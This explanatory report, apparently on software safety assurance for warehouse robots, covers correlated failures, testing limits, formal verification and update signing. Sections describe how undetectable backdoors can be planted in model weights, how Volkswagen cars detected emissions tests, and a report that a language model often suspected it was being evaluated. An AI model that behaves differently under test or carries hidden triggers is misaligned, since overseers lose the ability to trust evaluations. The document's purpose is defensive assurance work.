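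Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, used this picture to work out how often two programs fail together. Imagine all the programs that team A might have written for a job, and let θA(x) be the share of them that would fail in situation x. This is the difficulty of x for team A, and θB(x) is its difficulty for team B. If the teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail in situation x is θA(x) × θB(x). Over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs, the chance is the average

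P(both fail) = E[θA × θB]

Each program's own failure probability is the average of its difficulty, so pA = E[θA] and pB = E[θB]. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which gives

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for one team also tend to be hard for the other. Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities leaves this term out.

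Suppose 99% of situations are easy, and each program fails in them with probability 0.0001. The other 1% are hard, perhaps because a worker is crouching behind a pallet, and each program fails in them with probability 0.1. Each program's overall failure probability is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

Multiplying that by itself gives about 0.0000012. But the two programs actually fail together with probability

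0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0001

which is about 83 times as high. Once the decision software has failed, the situation is very probably a hard one, so the checker fails about one time in 11 instead of one time in 910.

Now suppose the two teams find different situations hard. The decision software uses a camera and fails more often in the dark, which makes up 1% of situations. The checker uses a LiDAR and fails more often around glass, which also makes up 1%. Each program is as reliable as before, but the number of joint failures depends on how often darkness and glass coincide.

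| Overlap of the hard situations | Joint failures per million situations | Compared with simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness and glass never coincide | 0.2 | About one sixth |
| They coincide by chance, in 0.01% of situations | 1.2 | The same |
| They always coincide | 100 | About 83 times |

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model covers the case where both teams always find the same situations hard, which is the worst possible case according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. If the teams never find the same situations hard, their programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible when the teams use different methods. For an operator choosing a checker, a different method or kind of sensor therefore matters more than a different manufacturer.

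### A checker that may be perfect

Engineers usually don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a method that doesn't require it for very simple checkers. An assessor estimates the probability that the checker contains any fault that could make it fail, instead of estimating how often it fails.

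The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it faultless. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be free of faults.

Let pA be the probability that the main program fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the checker is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The argument has four steps:

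1. If the checker is perfect, the system is safe whatever the main program does.
2. If the checker is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main program fails.
3. The system can then fail only if the main program fails and the checker is imperfect.
4. The checker's authors either left a fault in it or didn't, long before today's demand arrived. For a known pA, its imperfection therefore doesn't change the chance that the main program fails today.

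The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If the main program fails once in 1,000 demands and the checker has a 1% chance (pB) of being imperfect, the system fails at most 0.001 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 100,000 demands. The two numbers can be multiplied because pB is the probability that the checker contains a fault, and a hard situation can't add a fault to a finished checker. Two failure rates couldn't simply be multiplied, because hard situations can make both programs fail together.

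The bound has conditions. Either part must be able to bring the robot to a safe state without the other, and nothing may defeat both at once. Since no assessor can rule that out, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for common causes, such as a broken shared sensor or a wrong safety requirement:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C in a well-designed system, which doubles the example's result to about 0.00002. A tenfold improvement in the checker would then reduce it only to 0.000011. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of the same size, and don't accept claims that common causes are rarer.

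Any figure for pB is hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 0.01 and 0.0001 are credible for simple, formally verified software, but they admit that nobody had experience of assessing such a probability. A proof helps only if the specification behind it is right. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that in the worst case even an endless run of successful tests doesn't raise confidence in perfection, because a program with an extremely rare fault would probably pass them too.

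Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, quasi-perfection, which allows the checker a failure probability of up to some tiny number ε per demand. If pB is now the probability that the checker misses even this standard, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

A reactor protection system might meet 100 demands in 50 years, so an ε of 0.0001 would give it about a 99% chance of never failing in that time. A checker in a busy warehouse could meet 100 demands in a few days. In the example, an ε of 0.0001 would raise the bound from 0.00001 to about 0.00011, while an ε of 0.000001 would raise it only to about 0.000011.

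All these figures concern missed dangers. A checker that kept the robot switched off would never miss one, so needless interventions require a separate estimate. Needless interventions can also be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. Monitoring equipment treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The equipment triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays. It had followed its rule exactly, so proving that its code implemented the rule would not have revealed the problem. A humanoid's checker could make the same error if it treated a sudden jump in joint speed as a sensor fault, because the joints may also move that fast when the robot is catching its balance.

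### What separately made robot programs share

Robot software acts continuously, so it makes more sense to count failures per hour than per demand. Littlewood and Rushby's bound on the system's failure rate is then the failure rate of everything the two programs share, plus the main program's failure rate times the probability that the checker is imperfect. Suppose the decision software issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Without shared parts, the system would fail at most once in 100,000 hours. But if both programs read one LiDAR, and once in 10,000 hours it fails in a way that prevents both from detecting people, the bound is 11 times as high. Adding a second sensor would then help far more than improving the checker, because making the checker ten times less likely to be imperfect would lower the bound by only about 8%.

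Programs can also share the software that cleans up a sensor's data. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. The aircraft had no differently designed backup for that algorithm. On a robot, a filter that deletes isolated LiDAR points as noise could delete a thin table leg or a person's ankle from the data that both programs receive.

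Two programs on one chip can stop together when it overheats or loses power. Running them on separate chips of the same design avoids that, but the chips share any design flaw, so it matters that Agility and FORT both rely on NVIDIA. Likewise, two computers with the same operating system can freeze because of the same timing bug, possibly after both receive the same update.

The checker's alarm may also depend on the system it checks. In February 2005, engines on an Airbus A340 ran short of fuel over Europe although other tanks held plenty. The active fuel computer was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that device's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Robot designers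 face the same temptation to restrict alarms when a checker stops the robot too often.

The specification is the hardest thing to make independent, because every team has to be told what to build. If it defines a person as an upright figure at least 1.4 metres tall, every program that follows it will miss a kneeling worker, however many suppliers are involved. The body maker often writes the specification, so an outside checker can repeat the body maker's mistake even if the body maker wrote none of its code. One remedy is to take the checker's requirements directly from the robot's safety case (a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for its use). Littlewood and Rushby recommend this for aircraft monitors.

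### Learned checkers and shared mistakes

When the checker is also a learned model, training data becomes another shared cause of failure. If two companies use the same public videos and datasets, any situation missing from them will be unfamiliar to both companies' models. Researchers have measured how much the mistakes of different AI models overlap, but mostly for language models that answer questions or write code.

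*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Such shared errors make a checker less reliable if it works out its own answer and approves the decision software's answer when the two match. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

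More recent models show the same pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them (3.3%). The usual estimate, based on the average correlation between pairs of models, was 0.11%, about 30 times too low. The gap remained when only one model per company was included. Some of the 16 questions may have had wrong official answers, but nearly all of them would have to for the gap to close. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

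Failures also seem to be most correlated on edge cases, and the dangerous moments when a robot most needs a checker are often edge cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code from 12 models, most of them small or since superseded, on 224 problems. Majority votes of five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when one model had written all five. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs.

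None of these experiments involved a robot, and models that control robot arms may not share mistakes as often as models that answer legal questions. Even so, given these results, a model maker that sells a learned checker for another company's learned model should have to show that the two fail in different cases.

The usual test of a checker doesn't show whether it fails separately from the decision software. Suppose a checker misses 5% of the dangerous commands in a standard test set, and the decision software issues one dangerous command in 1,000 tasks. Multiplying these rates gives one missed dangerous command in 20,000 tasks. But if the checker misses half of the dangerous commands that this particular decision software issues, the true rate is one in 2,000. The operator therefore needs to test the checker on the decision software's own mistakes, collected in simulation or with the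 robot behind a fence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, adds that this measurement has to be repeated after every model update.

Such tests can reveal dependence, but they can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that safety functions need, because joint failures at those rates are too rare to count. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this point about separately written programs in general. The bound for possibly perfect checkers doesn't apply to a learned checker either, since nobody could credibly claim that a large learned model has no faults. A learned checker can therefore add to a simple stopping rule, but not replace it.

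## Can tests or proofs rule out hidden behaviour?

Testing can show that a robot's software rarely fails in the conditions tested, but it can't rule out behaviour triggered only by a condition nobody tried. A mathematical proof can rule out such behaviour because it covers every possible input, but engineers can prove useful things only about fairly small programs. Large learned models are too big for existing proof tools, and cryptographers have shown that in some kinds of network, a trainer can hide a backdoor even from an examiner who can see every number in the model.

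### What failure-free hours show

Suppose a fleet of robots runs for n hours in total without a dangerous failure. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of a clean run that long is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n per hour, n hours of testing would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be far lower. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

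| Rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Below one in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| Below one in a million hours | 3 million | 125 days |
| Below one in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Below one in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

The second row is the level that Digit's safety functions must meet, and the third is level 3 of IEC 61508. Flight software needs a rate similar to the one in the last row, or lower. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, even 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years, on average, to produce their first failure.

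The arithmetic is easy, but its assumptions are hard to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their logs and read off a safety level. That works only if all of the following are true:

- The test is representative, so the robots meet each kind of situation as often in the test as they will in use.
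- Somebody detects every dangerous failure. A robot that swings a tote past a worker's head at full speed leaves nothing in the accident log if it misses.
- The failure rate is constant, and one run doesn't affect the next. Linux, for example, leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random numbers, so something of the previous run survives.
- The software stays the same, both during the test and afterwards.

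The last assumption is a poor fit for robots that receive over-the-air updates. If 1,000 robots get a new version every 30 days, each version runs for 720,000 hours, which is enough to show only that its rate is below one in 240,000 hours. If the model maker updates its model every night, each version runs for 24,000 hours, and the bound is one in 8,000 hours. A small update often hardly changes anything, but if the maker relies on that, the evidence for safety is its argument about the update, and somebody has to check that argument.

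Testing must also start over after each repair, because a repaired program is a new program. Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could instead extrapolate from the pace of earlier repairs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, it would take about 340,000 years to find the last bug that must be fixed to reach an aircraft-grade failure rate.

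Simulation accumulates test hours much faster. If 10,000 simulated robots each run ten times faster than real ones, they complete three million hours in 30 hours. But the bound then applies only to failures in simulation, and a simulator that leaves out reflections from plastic wrapping will never show a robot misjudging them. Someone also has to decide whether each output was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take longer than producing it.

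Ladkin and Littlewood are strict about whether past use represents future use. They describe a client whose logs recorded about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than three times what level 3 requires. They reject the figure because an operating system receives such a long sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown that the sequence will almost certainly never recur, so nobody could show that future use will match the past. Taken literally, this argument would rule out nearly all field experience with complex software, which seems too strict. A hundred million failure-free hours in similar conditions is still some evidence, though it can't support a precise failure rate.

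*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) describes the levels of software reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) takes a slightly more positive view and argues that engineers can justifiably quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such numbers, and a company that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

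Testing probably works best for a narrow robot function that testers can trigger on purpose, such as stopping for an approaching person. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails to stop less than once in 1,000 approaches, testers need 3,000 approaches without a failure. At one approach a minute, with a mannequin on a motorised trolley, the tests would take 50 hours. The result would still apply only to people who look and move like the mannequin.

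### Conditions missing from the test

Suppose a software fault appears only in a situation that arises once in ten million hours. A test of three million hours has about a 26% chance of including that situation. An operator might reasonably accept the remaining risk, because the situation will be just as rare in use.

This reasoning fails when somebody can choose the situation. A person who knows that a robot misbehaves when it sees a particular printed pattern can show it the pattern at any time. The failure rate measured in the test is correct only for a warehouse without the pattern. Trying random inputs won't find a well-chosen trigger either. If the trigger is a secret 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second may need up to 585 years to find it.

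Hidden conditions can also have innocent origins. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a maintenance mode that technicians enter with a special combination of inputs. In this mode, the software displays its internal data and routinely fails to perform its normal function. The operating history omits this mode because nobody considers it normal use, and the buyer may not know it exists. If the buyer's application occasionally sends that combination, software with a perfect record will occasionally fail.

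Deliberately disturbing the test conditions can reveal more than testing for longer, though it finds only the dependencies that testers think to check. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood recount, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that its software had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Likewise, setting a false date might have revealed the lock in the Polish train 31WE-015, which a 125-day trial ending in October would have missed.

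### Cars that recognised their test

A product can also detect a test and behave better until the test ends, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. Regulators measured the cars' emissions on rollers in a laboratory, where each car followed a published pattern of speeds and nobody turned the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the cars' software detected tests from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

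More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because Volkswagen's cars would have passed them all. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and published their findings in 2014. The road tests showed that emissions were too high, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and admitted the deception only in September 2015.

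An approval test for a robot could be just as easy to recognise. It may take place in an empty hall, with a mannequin instead of a worker and the same sequence of approaches each time. Nothing suggests that a robot maker has exploited this. An operator can still guard against it fairly cheaply by repeating some tests in its own warehouse, in an order and at times the maker doesn't know. A maker with live access to the robot could still notice the tests, so the robot should be offline during them if it can work that way.

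Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to detect emissions tests, but a learned model might pick up the difference between a test and ordinary use without anyone intending it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended, though this is not evidence about robots.

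### Backdoors that an examiner can't find

Volkswagen's cars ran ordinary code, which a specialist can read line by line, as Dragon Sector did with the trains' code. Nobody can read the numbers in a learned model, called weights, that way, and a trainer might hide a backdoor in them. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key could then manipulate the model in ways that nobody else can.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company can get any application approved by slightly altering it, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, and could sell this as an illicit service. The bank's test doesn't reveal this, because applications with exactly the right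 alteration almost never occur by chance.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can put such a backdoor into any model without an examiner who only feeds in inputs and looks at the outputs being able to detect it. An examiner without the key would need an infeasible amount of computing to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

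They also proved a result about examiners who have the complete model and its training data, but only for two simple families of network. Networks in the first family begin by transforming their input with random numbers that training never changes. Networks in the second have a single layer of units between input and output, while modern robot models have many. In the first family, the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because somebody without the key can produce stronger manipulated inputs than the key holder, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

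Bogdanov and colleagues extended the work to networks with many layers. Their theorem applies to a network that meets three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, and so shrinks it to a much shorter list. Training leaves this table alone.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. A small change going into them can't produce a very large change in the output, and a large change going in can't produce a very small one.
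3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

For any such network, a trainer can produce a backdoored version that is statistically almost identical to an honest one. An examiner who has every weight can do little better than guess which version it is, even with unlimited computing power. The trainer has the advantage of knowing where the special inputs are, but an examiner with unlimited power could find them by trying every input. Finding them would not show that the network is backdoored, because honest networks of this kind contain such inputs too.

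The guarantee depends on how much the first layer shrinks the input. If it turns n numbers into m, the examiner's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million numbers shrunk to 100, this is 0.01. In the paper's demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, the first layer turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers, which gives 0.57, too large to guarantee much. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for practical sizes to later work.

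The hidden advantage is also narrower than in the bank example. The key holder can change any input substantially while keeping the network's output almost the same. In the demonstration, the outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and an altered version of it were much closer together than the outputs for that picture and one of another ankle boot. On a robot, the key holder might alter a camera image while the network's description of the scene stays almost the same. The key holder can't use this to choose a particular output, such as an arm movement. Whether a trainer could hide a stronger kind of control in these networks is an open question.

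None of this shows that deployed robot models have backdoors, or even that they could have one of this kind. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that ordinary image classifiers fall outside their constraints, because their later layers reduce the data to a few categories. A robot control model usually learns its first layer and turns whole images into a short list of joint commands, so it probably breaks the first two constraints. However, Bogdanov and colleagues also cite two other 2026 papers on backdoors in more practical image classifiers, with weaker guarantees that the backdoor stays hidden. An inspector who finds no backdoor in a model's weights should therefore not certify that the model has none.

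Goldwasser and colleagues discuss some remedies that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The trainer could prove that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data, using random numbers the customer had supplied or checked. The proof would take considerably more work than the training. It would also suit customers who only rent computing power better than those who pay for expertise, as robot operators usually do.

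A customer could also train the delivered model a little further to try to disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their first kind of backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each input works only if the customer knows how large the hidden alterations can be, and a trainer who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works despite it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

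*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that cleans a model's answers without first establishing whether the model has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that the result starts again at 0 after 99. It is right on most inputs, but somebody has made it give a wrong answer to 30 + 50. The user picks a random number, say 17, and asks three other questions:

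- 30 + 17, which gives 47
- 50 − 17, which gives 33
- 47 + 33, which gives 80

The user gets the right answer without asking the question that the attacker prepared for. The program may still give a wrong answer to one of the three replacement questions. If the program is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user therefore repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

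This works because the right answer to one addition follows from the right answers to others. The 2024 method also depends on knowing something about the correct answers, but it requires no access to the suspect model's weights and no assumptions about how the trainer built it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. It also works for certain yes-or-no functions, called Fourier-heavy functions, in which a few simple patterns account for much of the output. These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the trainer planted a backdoor, but any single answer may still be wrong.

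Few robot models compute functions of this kind. The method could in principle clean a learned model that predicted stopping distance, which is a polynomial in the robot's speed, but an engineer can write that formula in one line and does not need a learned model. Cleaning a model that recognises people in camera images would be more useful, but nobody knows how to replace one image with several random ones whose correct answers would combine into the answer for the original. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work for real models.

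### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. Suppose the programmer implements the checker's stopping rule, v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d, in millimetres and stores v² as a 16-bit number, which can hold values up to 65,535. The program is correct at 250 mm/s, where v² is 62,500, but at 1,500 mm/s v² is 2,250,000, which is too large to store, so it wraps round to 21,776. With a deceleration of 3,000 mm/s², the program then computes a braking distance of less than 4 mm instead of 375 mm.

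Tests with a slow robot would miss this bug, no matter how many were run. An attempt to prove that the software always follows the rule would fail, and many tools would also report a speed at which the software breaks it.

A proof can exclude hidden triggers in the same way if it shows that the checker never passes a command that breaks the rule, whatever the inputs, the date or the values in memory. But what is proved has to cover the behaviour people are worried about. A checker with a lock like the one in the Polish trains could stop the robot every November and that proof would still hold, because a stopped robot breaks no rule about stopping distance. The inspector also needs a proof that the checker passes every command that meets the rule. The proofs about Safe-ROS's interceptor cover both properties.

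Everything outside the program remains an assumption. Butler and Finelli write that software is correct or incorrect only in relation to its specification, so a rule that assumes people stand still will be wrong when they walk, even if the program is proved to follow it. A proof also takes the program's inputs as given. If a LiDAR's beam passes through a glass door and the sensor reports 3 m of free space, the checker will behave exactly as proved and the robot will still hit the door.

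The processor has to execute the program correctly, and the robot has to run the version that the engineers verified. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, a safety function also never consists of software alone. A program calculates a value, and then a brake or valve has to act on it.

Engineers have to check most of these assumptions by measurement, which again requires many tests without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a brake fails less than once in 10,000 stops takes 30,000 failure-free stops. Brakes suit such tests better than learned models do, because wear follows known physical laws and a purely mechanical brake can't detect that it is being tested. Sensors are less straightforward, because a modern LiDAR contains its own software and somebody has to ask its maker the same questions.

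### Verifying the limits instead of the model

If nobody can verify a large model, engineers can try to verify limits on what the model can make the robot do. A checker that caps speed according to distance can be a few hundred lines long, and existing tools can analyse FEARL's small safety module. A backdoored model might command 3 m/s when its trigger appears, but the checker would still hold the motors to the permitted speed. Each update to the model makes its old test results less relevant, but a proof about the checker stays valid as long as the checker and the robot's body don't change.

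This advantage disappears if the checker relies on the model's description of the scene, because a hidden flaw that stops the network from detecting a change in its input would then affect the checker too.

Limits on movement also don't prevent a model from doing harm without moving dangerously, for example by halting work on the busiest day of the year. An operator who fears sabotage more than injury gets little protection from a verified speed limit, and will have to rely on tests, records of what the robot has done, and the ability to switch to another model.

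Some limits are also no easier to verify than the model. Checking "Never hand anyone a knife blade first" requires a program that can recognise knives, hands and the moment of handing over, which is almost certainly another learned model. Checking a limit such as "Never exceed 0.5 m/s within 1 m of an obstacle" requires only a distance and a speed.

Verifying the limits is therefore more feasible for speed, distance, force and where a robot may move, but this conclusion doesn't extend to harms that depend on what objects are or what people intend.

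## Who can change the software after approval?

A proof about a checker covers only the version that engineers verified, and whoever holds the robot's signing key can replace that version. If the body maker holds the only key, it can replace approved software at any time. Requiring a second signature from another party prevents the maker from doing this alone. Outsiders still need a way to confirm that the robot is running the software they examined, which is practical for ordinary programs but much harder for learned models.

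### What a signing key controls

A signing key has a private half, which the key holder keeps secret, and a public half, which the robot stores. To release an update, the holder computes the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that a standard formula derives from the whole file. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The holder signs the fingerprint with the private half. The robot then computes the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public half to check the signature against it.

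A valid signature shows who approved a file but doesn't show that the file is safe. Anyone who can change the public keys stored on the robot has more power than a signer, because they can add themselves as a signer.

A harmful update can be very small. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a guessing game played by two Nao humanoid robots, one standing in for a person and the other acting as an assistant. There were two buttons on the floor, and only the assistant had information about which one won. About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: going to either button, pointing to either button, or doing nothing. It predicted where each action would leave both players and scored the result by each player's distance from the losing button. A player standing on that button scored about 0.08, and one a metre away scored almost 1.

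Let h be the person's score and r the robot's own. One line of code determined what the assistant tried to maximise:

- With h, it waved and pointed to the right button when the person headed for the wrong one.
- With r, it went to the winning button itself and ignored the person.
- With −h, it directed the person to the losing button.

The software that predicted people's movements was the same in all three versions. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the abilities a robot needs to help people also equip it to harm them, so who controls its rules matters as much as how well it was built. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified that a model of a similar system followed its ethical priorities, but they assumed that somebody outside the system had already chosen them. Such a proof doesn't prevent a person who can edit the priorities from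 making the system follow harmful ones just as reliably.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot authenticate its rules with a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed. They doubted that this would deter determined designers or hackers, and argued for legislation instead. Such a server could also stop every robot that depended on it.

### An update that needs two approvals

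Suppose the body maker wants to release version 5.2 of the warehouse robot's software, and the robot accepts only updates that both the maker and an outside assessor have signed.

1. The maker builds the release and signs a short statement containing its fingerprint, its version number and the type of robot it is for.
2. The assessor receives the source code and the statement, rebuilds the release, and checks that the fingerprints match. It reads the changes and repeats the safety tests they could affect.
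3. If satisfied, the assessor signs the same statement.
4. The operator chooses when to install the update, and puts the robot in a safe state.
5. The robot computes the fingerprint of the file it received and checks both signatures. It also checks that the version number is higher than the installed one. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall an old version that has a known flaw and two valid signatures.
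6. The robot installs the file, or rejects it if any check fails, and logs the result with the fingerprint, the signers and the time.

The rule has to cover everything that can change the robot's behaviour, including model weights, speed limits, the stored public keys and the update program itself. If the maker could change the update program on its own, it could send a version that did not check for the second signature. Instructions from a cloud service are harder to cover, because they can change what a robot does without changing any file on it.

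An operator, instead of an assessor, could countersign updates. The Oslo bus operator Ruter is setting up ways to delay its manufacturer's updates and inspect them before they reach the buses. But few warehouses have anyone who can read a robot's source code, and an operator who signs a release without examining it controls only when it is installed.

Carmakers already use some of these methods. In an example from Uptane, a standard for vehicle software updates, a supplier signs new software for a brake controller and delivers it to the carmaker, which adds it to a repository with a list of conflicts with other parts. A second repository, the director, sends each vehicle instructions on what to install. Renesas' *Securing Automotive Over Air Software Updates* explains that the director's keys are online so that machines can respond quickly, while keys kept offline are harder to steal remotely.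 If a vehicle checks both repositories, an attacker needs more than one key to make it install malicious software. Uptane's deployment guide warns that small controllers that check only the director's instructions will install malicious software from anyone who has the director's key and can reach them.

In the brake example, however, the carmaker runs both repositories, so the owner has much less protection from the carmaker than from thieves. An operator who wants independence from the maker should ask which organisations hold the keys, as well as how many keys there are.

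### Lost keys

Requiring more signatures reduces the danger from a stolen key but increases the danger from a lost one. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, an organisation of professional cryptographers, had to void an online election because one of its three trustees had lost a key. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, explains that decrypting the result required all three keys, so that no two trustees could collude. The association decided to repeat the election with a system that needed only two of the three keys.

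Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and a 1% chance of being lost, all independently:

| Signatures the robot requires | Chance that a thief can approve an update | Chance that nobody can approve one |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's only key | 1% | 1% |
| The maker's and the assessor's | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of the maker's, the assessor's and the operator's | 0.03% | 0.03% |
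| One from the maker and one from the assessor, each of which has a spare key | 0.04% | 0.02% |

A two-of-three rule also lets the assessor and the operator repair the robots if the maker goes out of business. But it lets the maker and the operator, who may both want the robots to stop less often, approve an update without the assessor. Spare keys avoid this because the robot still needs a signature from each organisation, but they don't help if one of the organisations disappears.

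### Urgent fixes

Suppose someone publishes a flaw on a Friday evening that lets anyone within radio range take over the robot, like the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots. If the assessor doesn't work weekends, the robots stay vulnerable until Monday. An emergency path would let the maker install a fix with its own signature, under several conditions:

- The fix expires after 72 hours unless the assessor signs it.
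- It can't change the checker, the stored keys or the update program.
- The robot notifies the operator and the assessor immediately, and logs the maker's reason.

For those 72 hours, the maker can again run whatever it likes in the rest of the software. The maker also decides what counts as an emergency. If it could send another emergency fix whenever one expired, it would have permanent control. Limiting it to one fix every 30 days would cap that control at 10% of the time. Anyone who stole the emergency key would gain the same power, so the maker should keep that key offline.

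When a fix expires, the robot should stay in a safe state until the operator decides what to do, because going back to the old version would restore the flaw.

A narrower emergency path would let the maker only switch off functions on a list agreed in advance. Turning Bluetooth off would have blocked the Unitree attack without any new code. Switching off functions wouldn't repair a fault in the balance software, though. For faults like that, it is probably better to pay an assessor to be on call, because a maker who can get a response within four hours has little reason to act alone.

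### Does the file match the source code?

An assessor who reads source code must still confirm that the file sent to the robot was built from it. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that most users of open-source software download it already compiled. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If the robot's software is reproducible, the assessor can build it from the reviewed code and check that the result has the same cryptographic fingerprint as the file sent to the robot.

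Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons. *Kettle* (2026), a paper on tracing where software comes from, lists timestamps that compilers insert, file paths, and parallel steps that finish in a different order each time. Engineers can remove most of these differences, and large projects have done so. In May 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it would block new packages that can't be reproduced and updates that make a package irreproducible. More than 98% of packages already passed, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. Debian still allows exceptions on request. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, does something close to the assessor's job. It builds participating apps from source and compares the results with the developers' files, as *Understanding Build Reproducibility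 in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) describes.

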